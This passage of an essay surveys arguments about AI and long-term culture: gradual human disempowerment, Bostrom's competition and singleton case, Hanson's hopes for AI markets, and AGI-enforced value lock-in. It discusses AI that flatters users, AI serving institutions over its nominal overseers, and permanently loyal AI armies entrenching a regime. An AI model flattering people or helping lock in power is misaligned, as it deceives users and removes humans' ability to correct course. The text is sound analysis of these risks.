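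It argues that rich people would remain culture's main customers even if people stopped earning wages, because some would still own the companies and computers and receive the income from AI. If AI systems earned wages of their own, governments could tax them. AI might write nearly every song, but songs that no customer liked would not sell. Products that exploited people's weaknesses would leave their users visibly worse off, and others would copy people who were doing well instead.

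Copying successful people helps only when the harm from a mistake appears soon and affects the individuals who make it, so it does not prevent harms that a whole society suffers later. If Hanson is right about falling birth rates, high-status people are already spreading habits that will shrink their societies.

In a comment on the critique, Kulveit replies that culture forms customers' preferences, so whoever produces most of the culture has a great deal of influence over what customers will want. His example is anonymous social media accounts run by people in India and Pakistan, who earn little beyond the payments for their posts but influence the views of some of America's richest men. The critic answers that people will own the AI systems that produce culture and will therefore control this influence. That would help the owners, but systems serving the owners' interests would still shape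 what everyone else wants.

Kulveit also questions what "aligned" means. An AI system can do what its developer asks without doing what humanity would want on reflection. A government's AI might serve the state as an institution, while the ministers formally in charge only approved its decisions. He compares these ministers to the British monarch, in whose name officials have collected customs duties since about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a large say in how much to collect and could spend the money. Today the king has almost no say in either, although the agency that collects the duties is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs.

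Another commenter objects that kings lost their power more violently than this account suggests. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, James II lost his throne, and Louis XVI was guillotined. Later monarchs gave up power partly because they knew what had happened to these kings. On this reading, the decline of monarchy looks more like an ordinary violent takeover than gradual disempowerment.

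The same commenter finds a better parallel in the French court, which read Voltaire although he mocked it. An equally witty writer who flattered aristocrats might have pleased them more, but few writers were that good. AI could remove this shortage. If people who wanted to keep power in human hands paid for just 1 per cent of AI-generated writing, that share might still include more engaging material than anyone could read. Readers' preferences would then matter more than how much each side produced. But readers would also have to find that writing, which would be difficult if a recommender system put it at the bottom of the list.

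In "very rough" notes, the critic guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than misaligned AI causing a catastrophe or a few people taking extreme power. The critic also tries to make a better case for the other side. Companies might sell AI that flatters its users, because customers prefer flattery to unwelcome truths. People who profited from handing over control would adopt beliefs that justified doing so, and would treat warnings as attacks. The critic found this more convincing than expected, but still doubts that so many people would let themselves lose power.

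Jedlička, by contrast, objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. They describe many ways one loss of influence leads to another, but hardly any ways a loss provokes resistance. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's opponents of AI include screenwriters, who went on strike for rules on its use, and people who try to spoil the data that companies train it on. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, so they may be better able to organise than the Luddites were.

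He also expects different countries to follow different paths. The European Union has stricter laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, while China's government controls both AI companies and public debate. People whose jobs depend on AI could form a political bloc to defend it, and those who had lost work or independence could form one to oppose it. Such conflicts might stop, reverse or redirect the changes that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

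These mechanisms make a smooth slide into powerlessness less plausible, but Jedlička doesn't estimate how strong they are. He grants that the direct effects of machine-breaking often didn't last. If resistance wins back half of the influence people lose each year, they still lose influence, but more slowly. Workers have also had leverage because employers needed them, and a strike by people whose work AI can do cheaply would cost an employer very little. Resistance is therefore more likely to succeed before most people become economically unnecessary than afterwards.

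### Intelligence with nobody to enjoy it

Competition might produce a culture that served nobody even if no AI system deceived anyone. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) argued that evolution could keep producing more complex and intelligent forms of life while gradually eliminating everything people value. Intelligence would then keep growing, as Dick forecast, without doing any good.

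In one of Bostrom's two scenarios, people can upload themselves by scanning their brains in enough detail to run their minds as software. Engineers then learn to separate an uploaded mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An upload who needs to do accounts can rent an arithmetic module instead of keeping the skill. Others rent a module to put their thoughts into words, and later one to make decisions about their personal lives. Uploads who prefer to think for themselves are less efficient than the rest and lose out over time.

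This could leave an extremely productive economy of modules in which nothing is conscious. Bostrom compares these modules to companies, which people value only for what they do for human beings. He worries that the machines that win might have no experiences, so their wealth would benefit no one. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans, since he thinks a conscious machine could matter just as much as a person.

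He acknowledges this might not happen. Perhaps a language module works well only with an arithmetic module that has developed alongside it, and the most efficient combination is something like a whole human mind. But human minds evolved under the limits of human brains, so software that can copy its parts and send large amounts of data between them may work best when organised quite differently.

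In Bostrom's other scenario, minds stay conscious but do nothing except work. People enjoy jokes, music, sex, friendship and sport because these tastes helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. The same tastes may not help in a future economy. If the most successful workers were those who wanted only to do repetitive tasks without a break, they would multiply, and minds that took time off for such pleasures would become rare.

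This sounds far-fetched partly because recent history has been so different. Average income has risen for two centuries because the economy has grown faster than the population. Bostrom explains that the economy could outpace the population because people want few children and take many years to raise them. Uploads and AI systems could copy themselves almost instantly. If the economy doubled every four weeks but the number of uploads doubled every week, after four weeks twice as much income would be shared among 16 times as many uploads, and average income would have fallen by seven-eighths. Without limits on copying, incomes would keep falling until most minds could barely afford to run.

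Art and play might survive if they showed off their owner's abilities, as a peacock's tail does. Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt this. Much of the display in nature exists to attract mates, which software doesn't need. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly would provide better evidence of its abilities than a poem. Some displays also have little value in themselves. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in north-western North America, for example, rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of their own wealth.

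People could lose to such competitors without dying out. Suppose people begin with 99 per cent of the world's wealth and increase it by 2 per cent a year, while minds that only work own the other 1 per cent and increase it by 10 per cent a year. After a century, people are about seven times as rich but own only about 5 per cent of the total. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the other 95 per cent could have supported lives worth living. Someone who cares mainly about the people already alive might mind less, provided those people could keep what they had.

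### Why Bostrom wants a singleton

One of two ways Bostrom considers to prevent these outcomes is to stop minds that only work from coming into existence. He thinks this would fail, because learning and new combinations of modules would produce such minds unexpectedly, and some people would gladly become them. A society could prevent this only by banning nearly all experimentation, which he considers undesirable in itself.

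The other way is to change which kinds of agent succeed. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep their inner lives, or restrict what other kinds of agent may own. Bostrom doesn't expect the market to do this on its own. Powerful competitors might steal from people or bend the laws in their own favour. People's values might change over generations. And although millions of people might want such minds to exist in the distant future, each could leave the others to pay for them.

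One country acting alone would face competition from other countries. Suppose its subsidies reduce its growth from 10 to 9 per cent a year, while a rival that started with an economy of the same size keeps growing at 10 per cent. The country's economy would be about 40 per cent as large as its rival's after a century, and about 1 per cent as large after five centuries. If it foresaw this, it might abandon the subsidies long before then. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could sustain such a policy. A singleton could be a dictatorship, but it could also be a democratic world government, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that enforced itself.

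The conclusion depends on rich powers being able to take over poorer ones. In international relations, defence-dominance means that holding territory is much easier than conquering it. Forethought suggests that advanced technology might make this permanent, perhaps between star systems. A small, slow-growing society could then survive and keep its way of life without a world authority, though it would still lose unclaimed resources to faster-growing societies.

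Bostrom makes a similar concession about war. Advanced minds might be able to prove that they would stay loyal to an alliance forever. Some that still enjoyed life could then negotiate a place on the winning side and be safe from then on. He regards this as a wasteful and dangerous route to what would effectively be a singleton anyway.

Bostrom doesn't claim that either scenario is likely, only that nobody has good reason to assume evolution will continue in a desirable direction. He also warns that a singleton could become an inescapable, oppressive regime. His argument therefore does little to justify setting up a world government now, but it is a good reason not to treat rising intelligence as proof that things are going well.

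### Hanson's hope for AI

Hanson views competition much more favorably. He thinks human culture is drifting because selection no longer removes harmful norms. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he suggests that markets among AI systems could provide that selection, if broadly human-level AI or uploads arrive before today's civilization falls. Most people object to letting capitalism run more of human life, but they seem to mind less if it runs the lives of AI systems.

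Such selection could work roughly as it does among firms. Suppose a thousand companies are made up of AI workers and have different customs for settling disputes, training newcomers and deciding what to build. Companies with wasteful customs lose money and close, and others copy the ones that do well. A company made of software could go through this in weeks, and its customs could disappear without a village starving. In *The End of Culture*, Hanson argues that drift happens mainly because capitalism changes the things it controls faster than the rest of culture can keep up. He infers that letting capitalism run everything would solve the problem.

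He sees two attitudes that could prevent this. People who loved AI too much might protect it from markets, as they protect themselves. People who feared it too much might pass laws that tied it to human culture, so that more competitive AI cultures could never evolve. He hopes people will take a middle view and regard AI as neither sacred nor satanic.

Hanson and Bostrom, whose paper cites Hanson's work on the economics of uploads, both expect competition among minds that copy themselves quickly to favour whatever spreads, whether or not people like it. They disagree about whether the results would be worth having. The AI cultures that Hanson hopes for could turn out to be the joyless ones that Bostrom fears, and Hanson might oppose a law to protect people's inner lives.

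Hanson's hope also depends on who or what benefits from being "adaptive". A reader commenting on his post asks why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut people out. The reader distinguishes a culture that spreads itself from one that helps its members have children, and both from an AI system that earns its owner enough money to pay for more copies. Capitalism may be good at producing such AI systems while lowering human birth rates.

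| Argument | What spreads | What helps it spread | What people could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Cultural variants that AI systems can carry | Attention and usefulness to institutions | Influence over culture, and the protection of being needed |
| Bostrom | Copies of minds or modules, with the resources they control | Productivity | Consciousness, or lives worth living |
| Hanson | The norms of AI firms, and copies of the AI that follows them | Profit | Human values that don't pay |

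Markets among AI systems would therefore not correct the drift that Hanson sees in human culture. If people kept having too few children, AI firms could thrive while the human population shrank. That would be a solution only for someone who wanted civilization to continue in some form, with or without people.

The selection might also be weaker than he hopes. He thinks human culture has suffered from having too few independent variants, and a thousand firms running copies of the same few models might have the same problem. Profits quickly show whether customers like a product, but they are a much poorer guide to whether a norm will still be doing good in two hundred years. An investor who expected to live that long might, however, care more about the norm's long-term effects.

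### Values that never change

AI could also stop values from changing at all. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the mental work people can, could perfectly preserve a detailed statement of almost any values. They also argue that institutions built on AGI could competently pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Values are locked in once powerful actors are very unlikely ever to adopt values outside a narrow range.

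Rulers have often wanted their values to last, but they died, their heirs disagreed with them, and officials misread or ignored their instructions. Forethought describes how a dominant world power could use AGI to avoid these problems. It would train an AGI to understand a constitution and want to enforce it, give it control over an AI police force and army, and store copies of it in many places. Officials could reload the original AGI to check that the working systems, which would learn and change, still interpreted the constitution as its founders had intended.

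Digital copying makes the preservation part plausible. Suppose an institution keeps nine copies of its founding values, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of corruption in any year. At the end of each year, it corrects every copy that differs from the majority. The majority can be wrong only if at least five copies fail in the same year, which would happen about once in 80 million years. This protects against accidents, but not against a mistake in the original, a flaw in all the copies or deliberate tampering.

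AI would also make loyalty easier to maintain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a regime can never be certain of its human supporters, but could make AI supporters permanently loyal. Forethought imagines Stalin uploading himself and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with his copies. Rulers might also design the next generation to approve of them, and would then not need surveillance or terror. Nobody would be left who wanted anything else, so the self-concealing loss Sahoo describes would be complete.

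A regime wouldn't need all these powers at the start. It might first secure itself for ten years, use that time to develop ways of staying in power for another twenty, and then for forty more. Forethought calls this lock-in escape velocity. If the chance of losing power is 10 per cent in the first ten years, 5 per cent in the next twenty, and keeps halving as the periods double, the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting forever. If the chance stays at 10 per cent in every period, the regime is certain to fall eventually, but it has a 35 per cent chance of lasting more than 10,000 years.

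*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) explains why even well-meant lock-in could do harm. Any statement of human values is incomplete, and a governing system built on it could outlast the moral understanding of the people who wrote it. If the rulers of 1700 had built such a system, it might still enforce slavery.

Hanson doubts that lock-in is likely. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his reply to an earlier version of MacAskill's argument, argues that something can live forever without keeping the same values. Cities, clubs and nations can last for centuries, yet their values change a great deal. Software can also last indefinitely, but it stops working well as everything around it changes. The only convincing way he sees for one power to take over the world is a sudden explosion of machine intelligence, which he considers improbable. He thinks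 even a power that ruled the Earth would have to compete with alien civilizations in about a billion years.

Consulting stored copies of the founders, which a city can't do, would solve part of this problem. But the copies would know nothing about later inventions and conflicts. They might judge new cases badly without learning about them, and that learning might change their values. The proposal by Finnveden and colleagues therefore requires AGI that can keep learning without changing what it ultimately wants. No one has shown how to build such a system, or how to verify that its goals would stay the same for a million years.

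Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, called lock-in one of the weakest parts of his case. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he admitted that his treatment of it was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. The best support he could offer was informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and lock-in*, which Riedel later co-wrote, made the case more detailed, but it is still an argument about what would be technically possible. MacAskill isn't confident that lock-in will happen, though he thinks it likely enough to be worth preparing for.

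Locking in values also wouldn't have to stop the rest of culture from changing. A constitution that fixed who held power could leave people and AI systems free to invent new music, mathematics and food. Bostrom thinks a singleton could permit experiments and step in only if an experiment threatened its basic rules. But rulers who wanted to stay in power might see greater intelligence as such a threat. They could then keep intelligence at a level they considered safe, and the technology Dick expected to fulfil his forecast would cause it to fail.

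Better alignment makes AI less likely to shift culture away from serving people, but it also makes it easier for a few people to use AI to lock in everyone's values. Measures against one danger can therefore increase the other. MacAskill has proposed that humanity spend a long time reflecting on its values before doing anything irreversible, and he accepts that keeping options open would require some lasting institutions. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* warns that an authority strong enough to limit competition during this period would be strong enough to impose its own values. An expiry date would help only if the authority could not extend its own term.
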